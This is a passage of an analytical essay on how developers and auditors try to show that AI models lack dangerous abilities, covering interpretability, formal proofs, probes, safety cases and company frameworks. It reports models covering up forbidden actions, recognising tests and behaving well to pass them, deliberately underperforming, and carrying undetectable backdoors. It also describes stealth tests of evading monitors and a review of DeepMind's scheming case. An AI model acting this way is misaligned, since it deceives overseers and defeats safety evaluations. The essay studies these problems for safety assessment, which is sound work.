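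Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change and does not argue that a full account is impossible. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the team is often asked to find out why. Models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so reading its output reveals less. Sparse autoencoders are still used for such work, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June call them a valuable tool.

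Other researchers have become more optimistic about the original aim. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that superposition was a misreading of early evidence and that researchers can study neurons directly. A neuron's activity can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata treats these two "poles" separately. In preliminary checks of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related ones, and between 2 and 4 percent remained unexplained. Cammarata cautions that these figures depend on what counts as one job.

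A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supports part of this with measurements on a newer open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote short descriptions of the model's neurons. Using only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activity raised Qwen's prediction error by only 2.9 percent.

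If these results hold up, neurons have a great advantage over dictionary features for an inventory, because anyone can count them and be sure that none is missing. But the explanations would still be incomplete. If 2 percent of poles are unexplained, a model with a million poles has 20,000 unexplained ones. The 2.9 percent is also an average over ordinary text, and a rare ability could depend on the weak activity that the researchers removed. In a reply titled *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that the field set out partly to anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations, and that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the methods work on those laboratories' models.

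### From a list of features to a list of abilities

Even if researchers had found every feature of a model, they would not have a list of its abilities. A feature for buffer overflows, a common kind of security flaw, would show that the model represents the concept, but not how often, if ever, the model can find such a flaw in a real program and write code that exploits it.

To get from a list of features to a list of abilities, researchers would first have to know how features affect one another. Among 34 million features there are about 1.2 × 10^15 ordered pairs, and the weights don't clearly show which pairs matter. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that even a perfect list of features would not solve this problem. Features affect one another through a channel with far fewer dimensions than there are features, so the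 weights imply connections between unrelated features. Some of these connections are large even though the two features never occur together in ordinary text. They studied this in a model with a single layer.

A tester can't delete the connection between two features from the analysis just because they have never been active together in millions of tokens. The connection may be useless, or it may matter only for a prompt that nobody has tried.

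Researchers would then have to work out what the connected features do over a whole task. Claude Mythos Preview's attack on HAWK took 60 hours, and explaining how the model produces one token would explain only a tiny part of that process.

Some abilities may have no feature of their own. The Google DeepMind essay borrows an argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit representations from tacit ones. One chess program might store the rule for how knights move and look it up. Another might have circuits and habits that together always produce legal knight moves, with no part that represents the rule. Someone searching a list of the second program's features for "knows how knights move" would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that the program lacked the ability.

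To conclude from a model's internals that it lacks an ability, a researcher must assume that any model with that ability has at least one of a specified set of features. This may be plausible for some abilities, but the researcher would have to argue for it in each case, and tacit knowledge is a reason to doubt it.

### Proofs about small networks

Formal verification works from the weights and needs no list of features. It tries to prove that a network has a given property for every input in a given range. For example, a tester might want to prove that the network that computes the distance of a number x from zero never outputs more than 10 when x is between −10 and 10. That network has one neuron for positive x and one for negative x.

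A quick method tracks only the range of each neuron. Each one outputs something between 0 and 10, so their sum is between 0 and 20. This is true but too loose to prove the claim, because it ignores the fact that the two neurons are never active together. The tester can fix this by splitting the problem:

- If x is between 0 and 10, the second neuron outputs 0, so the total is x, which is at most 10.
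- If x is between −10 and 0, the first neuron outputs 0, so the total is −x, which is also at most 10.

The two cases cover infinitely many inputs and leave no exceptions, which no amount of sampling could achieve. Splitting into cases adds computation, because each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce 2^300 cases.

Verification software can often avoid most of them. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons and five inputs. For example, they proved that a network would always give a certain kind of advice when another aircraft was in a given position. Later tools can handle much larger image classifiers, but they usually prove only local claims, such as that no slight change to one photograph will change its label.

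Network size is one obstacle to verifying language models. Another is that a verifier needs the property in mathematical form. Unlike "the output never exceeds 10," the property "the output never helps a novice build a weapon" has no such form.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to output the largest number in a short sequence, then used interpretability to help prove lower bounds on how often the models were right. For sequences of four numbers with 64 possible values each, there are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, inputs. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but each additional number multiplies the work by 64.

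A shorter proof uses an explanation of how the model works. If the model attends most to the largest number and then copies it, the proof only has to bound how much the other numbers could disturb this process, without checking every sequence separately. The researchers compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism. More faithful explanations also gave tighter bounds.

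Their main obstacle was what they call structureless errors, small deviations from the explanation that follow no simple pattern. A proof must assume that these errors could all combine in the worst way, so the bound weakens as they accumulate. The unexplained variance in a large model would cause the same problem for an inventory.

Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on how often a model succeeds, which also support a positive entry. Proving that an ability is absent would require an upper bound. The same approach could in principle provide one, but the proof would have to cover every way the model might succeed, not just the mechanism researchers had found.

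### Estimating risk with a probe

A more modest use of internals is to look for one known condition. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activity and guesses whether some condition holds, such as whether the model has recognised a test. Srivastava, whose black-box bounds depend on how rarely tests trigger a behaviour, also considers a tester with such a probe. The hidden condition, or trigger, is either on or off for each input. The probe's quality is

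γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1

where α₀ is the share of "off" inputs that it labels correctly and α₁ is the share of "on" inputs that it labels correctly. A perfect probe has γ = 1, and a coin toss has γ = 0.

The tester wants to estimate the average harm in real use, on a scale from 0 to 1, to within ε_R. The chance of missing by more than that must be at most η. Srivastava states that the following number of inputs from real use, and the same number from the test source, is enough:

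m ≥ (18/(γ²ε_R²)) log(12/η)

If the probe is right 90 percent of the time in both cases, γ is 0.8. With ε_R and η both at 0.05, m is about 61,700. If the probe is right only 55 percent of the time, γ is 0.1 and m rises to about 3.9 million. The stated m does not depend on how rare the trigger is in tests, which would be a great improvement on black-box testing.

However, the tester has to know α₀ and α₁. Suppose the probe flags 18 percent of real inputs. If it is right 90 percent of the time whether the trigger is on or off, the trigger is on for (0.18 − 0.1)/0.8, or 10 percent, of them. But if it detects only half of the "on" inputs and is still right on 90 percent of the "off" ones, the true share is (0.18 − 0.1)/0.4, or 20 percent. To measure α₁, the tester needs examples in which the trigger is known to be on, and someone looking for an undiscovered behaviour does not have them.

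The derivation also has a flaw when triggers are rare. Suppose the trigger is on for 10 percent of both test and real inputs, always causes harm, and is the only source of harm, so the true average harm is 0.10. With the same 90 percent probe, half of the flagged inputs have the trigger on, so their average harm is 0.5, and the average for unflagged inputs is about 0.012. Srivastava's correction changes these two figures to about 0.56 and −0.05, and the final estimate is near 0.01, however many samples the tester collects. Accounting for the sizes of the two groups would remove this bias, but the new estimate would need its own bound.

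A tester who can run the model on real inputs and judge the responses doesn't need the probe to estimate average harm. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of 738 scores is within 0.05 of the true average harm with 95 percent confidence. The probe is more useful when responses are hard to judge, or when someone wants to find the few inputs that deserve a closer look. But it detects only the condition it was built for, so it can help settle one entry on an inventory but can't show that the inventory is complete.

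### What auditors gain from fuller access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that outside auditors should be able to do more than prompt a model and read its outputs. With white-box access, auditors can use the weights to calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to bring out a behaviour, instead of guessing. They can also fine-tune the model and study its internal activity. Casper and colleagues also argue for "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

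Looking inside a model strengthens a claim that it lacks an ability, because the search is more likely to find the ability if it exists. In a 2025 exercise described in *AI Safety at the Frontier*, teams of auditors investigated a model that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden objective. The teams with access to the model and its training data found the objective, but the team that could only send prompts did not. Analyzing the training data and sparse autoencoder features worked best, although keyword searches required knowing what to look for.

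Examining a model's internals can also correct a misleading test result. Nanda and colleagues recount that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a misalignment rate of 0 percent on Anthropic's existing tests because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When researchers partly suppressed its internal representation of being tested, the rate rose to about 8 percent. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one copy of a model to describe internal activity in words and another to rebuild the activity from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it. The training rewards only accurate reconstruction, not truthful descriptions, so the researchers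 checked these findings with other methods.

Developers have reasons to limit access, because leaked weights would give competitors or criminals the whole model. Casper and colleagues suggest auditors could work through an interface that runs white-box methods without releasing the weights, or at a secure site, under legal duties of confidentiality.

But even full access has provable limits. Goldwasser and colleagues, who showed how to hide a behaviour from black-box testers, also proved that one simplified way of training a network allows a backdoor that no efficient auditor can detect, even with all of the network's weights and training data. The proof relies on a standard cryptographic assumption. A dishonest developer hides the backdoor in the random numbers used in training, so an auditor would also need evidence of how the developer chose them.

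## How safety cases and rules state bounded claims

Neither testing nor inspection can prove that a general-purpose model lacks every dangerous ability, but developers still have to decide whether to release it. Some justify the decision with a safety case, a form of argument long used in the aerospace, nuclear and car industries, as Feakins notes in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The writer of a safety case breaks a broad safety claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence. Readers can then see where the argument depends on a complete list of the model's abilities.

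### The inability argument

In an inability argument, a developer claims that a system cannot cause a given harm, even without safeguards, because it lacks the ability. If the system has the ability, the developer must argue instead that safeguards would prevent the harm or that the system would reliably behave well. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability argument that consists of a set of red lines and evidence that the system has not crossed any of them.

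Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through the argument for cyberattacks:

1. **Objective.** The developer claims that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. **Threat models.** The developer lists ways of causing harm with the model, each with an attacker, a method and a target. For example, the model might enable someone without security skills to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity could.
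3. **Proxy tasks.** The developer chooses tasks that stand in for the real attack, such as exercises in which the player breaks into a practice system.
4. **Evaluation.** The model attempts the tasks, alone or with human help. The claim stands if the results show that the model does not raise an unskilled person to the apprentice's level.

Each step down this list needs a supporting assumption, and most of these are assumptions of completeness.

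| Step | What the developer assumes to be complete |
|---|---|
| From overall safety to cyber risk | The list of risk areas, such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |
| From cyber risk to threat models | The list of attackers, methods and targets |
| From threat models to proxy tasks | The ways of carrying out the attack that the tasks represent |
| From proxy tasks to test results | The prompts, tools and other means of elicitation |

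The developer also has to assume that several risks, each acceptable alone, are acceptable together.

Goemans and colleagues shorten the list of threat models by choosing those that require the least skill. They reason that a model that cannot help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. This inference is more reliable for people than for models, which can fail at things people find easy, as Kelly and colleagues' exam showed. A model might fail an apprentice's exercise because it misreads a screenshot, yet find a flaw in source code that experts had missed.

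Goemans and colleagues accept that a developer may be unable to foresee the threat models for attacks unlike any known ones, and they rely on monitoring after release. The developer must show that it would notice a new kind of attack, revise the safety case and respond effectively. In effect, the developer promises to extend its list of threat models instead of claiming that the list is complete. That promise is weaker when the developer has published the model's weights, because it cannot then withdraw every copy.

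### Assumptions that evaluators should declare

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulators should require developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests and justify them to outside experts. If the justification is inadequate, development should stop, even if no test has found a danger. For a model that already exists, evaluators have to assume that:

- they have considered every relevant threat route, including routes that only the model might notice;
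- a model that fails the proxy tasks would also fail at the dangerous task;
- they have adequately elicited the model's abilities.

Barnett and Thiergart think that developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, because evaluators then need to find only the routes that attackers could find. Even this is difficult if the attackers include governments. They see no clear way to justify the assumptions for a model acting on its own. In their companion paper, they suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might spot biological threats that people would miss. They also give an example of inadequate elicitation, in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 percent of the buffer overflows in one benchmark, but with new scaffolding exploited 71 percent on a single attempt.

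Developers also want to know whether their *next* model will be dangerous, so they test for precursors, which are simpler abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. For example, a model will probably be able to write basic programs before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. If the dangerous ability requires the precursor, a model without the precursor cannot have the dangerous ability. This would be useful for an inventory, since the absence of one precursor could rule out many abilities at once.

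The precursor must also appear early enough to give a warning. Suppose a developer tests its models each time the computing power used for training has grown fourfold. If the precursor appears just after one test, nobody will see it until the next, when training uses almost four times as much computing power. So the dangerous ability must need at least four times as much computing power as the precursor, or it may appear before that next test.

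Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can predict the size of this gap, and that the two abilities may appear together if they have a common cause. Better training methods can also produce new abilities without more computing power. A long record of precursors appearing first would be some evidence that the method works, but no such record existed when they wrote. They also warn that models may become dangerous before there have been enough generations to build one.

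### Google DeepMind's argument about scheming

In May 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case that reduced a long list of possible harms to two abilities. It concerned scheming, in which a misaligned model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe the argument as follows:

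1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about its own deployment and using them.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

DeepMind based its standard for stealth on a comparison with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to evade it.

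The argument has three advantages. It does not require proof that the model's aims are good, which nobody knows how to provide. It also avoids listing every possible act of sabotage, because every such act would require the same two abilities. And DeepMind needs to be right about only one of the two. Suppose it was 90 percent sure that Gemini lacked stealth and equally sure that it lacked situational awareness. If the two judgements were independent, the chance that both were wrong would be 1 percent.

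DeepMind tested stealth with five tasks and situational awareness with eleven, and made the tests public. In one stealth task, the model had to take a forbidden opportunity and remove the traces. In another, it had to phrase prohibited content so that a monitoring system would miss it. Gemini did poorly on both.

### What the external reviewers found

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They praised its clear structure and open discussion of possible weaknesses, but concluded that it did not support such a strong claim.

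One problem was test coverage. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tasks checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its work. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests instead of eleven. Most of the tests also took place in a single session, so they could not show what a model with memory might learn about its situation over weeks of use. The reviewers found only two of the five stealth tasks meaningfully informative.

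The tests also examined little more than the language model itself. In use, a model may have tools, stored notes and instructions that describe its surroundings, and the reviewers argue that these could supply some of the awareness and stealth it lacks. The reviewers also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind's claim therefore did not fully specify the conditions of use it covered.

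Deliberate underperformance is especially troublesome here because a model with strong situational awareness is more likely to recognise a test of that ability, and so has a better chance of failing it on purpose. This is a practical concern, since Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Underperformance would also remove the benefit of using two sets of tests. If a model failed both on purpose, both judgements would be wrong for the same reason, and the 1 percent could rise to as much as 10 percent.

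The reviewers doubt that black-box tests could ever be enough. Safety engineers often require a failure probability of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm, and black-box tests cannot show that an AI model meets this standard, just as they could not for aircraft software. DeepMind could reply that the standard is too strict for a model used inside a company, but it did not propose another figure, so readers cannot tell how much evidence it considered sufficient.

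The reviewers also objected to the claim that severe harm requires top human-level stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital cost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither event involved stealth. These examples count against DeepMind's broad claim that the model could not cause severe harm, but less against its narrower argument about scheming, because both were accidents. Knight Capital's loss also falls short of the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which starts at $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths.

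If either ability alone could be enough, as the reviewers believe, DeepMind would have to show that Gemini lacked both. Two independent judgements, each 90 percent likely to be right, are both right only 81 percent of the time.

The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did not show these abilities in DeepMind's tests, and weak support for the claim that it lacked them in real use. That seems a fair reading of the evidence. The reviewers judged the argument by the standards for a deployment decision, although they could not establish whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research.

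DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the review contains no reply from the company. DeepMind had already raised ten of the 20 objections in the reviewers' detailed list, including underperformance and tests that might be too specific. It still expected its conclusion to hold for the near future, and limited it to immediate successors within four months. The reviewers complain that DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

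### What rules and company policies require

Current rules and company policies mostly combine a list of dangers with a duty to look for others. The EU's code for general-purpose AI requires signatories always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks and do open-ended testing meant to reveal unexpected behaviour, but they do not have to show that they found everything. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* notes that loss of control also appears in California's Senate Bill 53 and some companies' policies, although policymakers do not yet agree on what it means.

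Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April, and it was still the newest version in late September, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+* (2026). Google sets its critical capability levels by studying the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm, and says it continues to look for other areas of risk. It treats a model that reaches none of these levels as acceptable for release, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. This is an inability argument, and it works only if the listed areas and paths are complete. Yet the framework calls for a safety case only when a model has reached a critical level.

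Google also relies on precursors, setting alert thresholds that should warn of a critical level before the next full assessment. Version 3.1 adds a lower level for stealth and situational awareness, which a model reaches when Google "cannot rule out" that it could significantly undermine human control. Stealth here means the ability to get around basic oversight, a much lower bar than matching the best human saboteurs. The new level addresses part of the reviewers' criticism, although Google published the framework ten days before the review. It also shifts the burden of proof, as OpenAI did with Astra, by making doubt about an ability a reason for precautions.

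In September, Google withheld its most powerful model from the public, as Digital Journal reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model, covers the same areas as the framework. It has sections on deliberate underperformance in the weapons tests and on the key assumptions behind the loss-of-control assessment.

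OpenAI tracks a category of danger only if it can identify a plausible causal path to severe harm, among other conditions. An ability therefore cannot enter the tracked list until someone has worked out how it could cause such harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models and that no third party validates them.

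Anthropic comes closest to declaring its assumptions as Barnett and Thiergart propose. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight claims about misalignment, one of which is "Threat modeling is sufficient". Stating this separately gives critics a specific claim to challenge. Another of the eight is that Anthropic's models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", which *making sense of the misalignment risk model* calls the most important claim in the report. This wording is weaker than DeepMind's "could not", and Anthropic lists the possibility that it has underestimated these capabilities among the report's limitations. In its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), Anthropic also warned that it lacked high confidence in its elicitation of sabotage abilities.

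The August report also shows how an inability argument can weaken as models improve. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased model, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered increases in ability. If every recent model gets nearly full marks on a test, the results cannot show that the newest one lacks some further ability.

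In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, the researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted that inability arguments would soon fail and that developers would have to show that their safeguards work. This has happened for some abilities. OpenAI can no longer argue that Astra lacks critical cyber abilities, and Anthropic treats CB-1 as present in its models. But Anthropic still uses an inability argument for CB-2, so a single safety assessment can rely on safeguards for one ability and on the model lacking another.

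### A bounded claim written out

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers a sample claim that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". It accompanies this with the claim that safety training makes the system refuse harmful requests in the scenarios tested. But a refusal does not show that a model lacks an ability, and the tested scenarios cannot include every modification. The following claim about an imaginary model is much narrower:

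> Model M, with its weights of 1 December 2026, succeeds in fewer than 1 percent of attempts to find and exploit a memory flaw in a program drawn at random from a fixed list of 500. Each attempt may use a debugger, a code editor and up to 10 million tokens, but no web access. The claim covers three fixed prompts, each used with the original model and with a copy fine-tuned on 300 worked examples. Testers made 299 independent attempts in each of the six set-ups, and all failed, which gives 95 percent confidence. The claim expires after 1 March 2027, or sooner if the weights or tools change.

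The six set-ups require 1,794 attempts, which would cost about $90,000 at $50 each. Others can check the resulting claim. A critic can repeat the attempts, argue that 1 percent is too high, or object that real attackers would spend more than 10 million tokens. The critic could also point out that the model might exploit four of the 500 programs every time and still average only 0.8 percent. If that would be dangerous, the developer can test each program separately.

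The claim "The model lacks dangerous capabilities" does not specify the model's version, which capabilities count as dangerous, how often the model would have to succeed, or what help it may have. If someone showed that the model could exploit one of the programs, the model's developer could reply that this flaw was not dangerous.

To justify releasing Model M, the developer has to argue, in addition to the bounded claim, that the 500 programs resemble the systems attackers would target and that attackers have no better ways to elicit the model's abilities than the testers had.

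Companies that build products on a model could use such claims in their own safety cases. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) studies an imaginary robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, and reports that developers do not currently supply safety cases for this purpose. With the claim above, a company that connected Model M to the web would at least know it had to test the model again.
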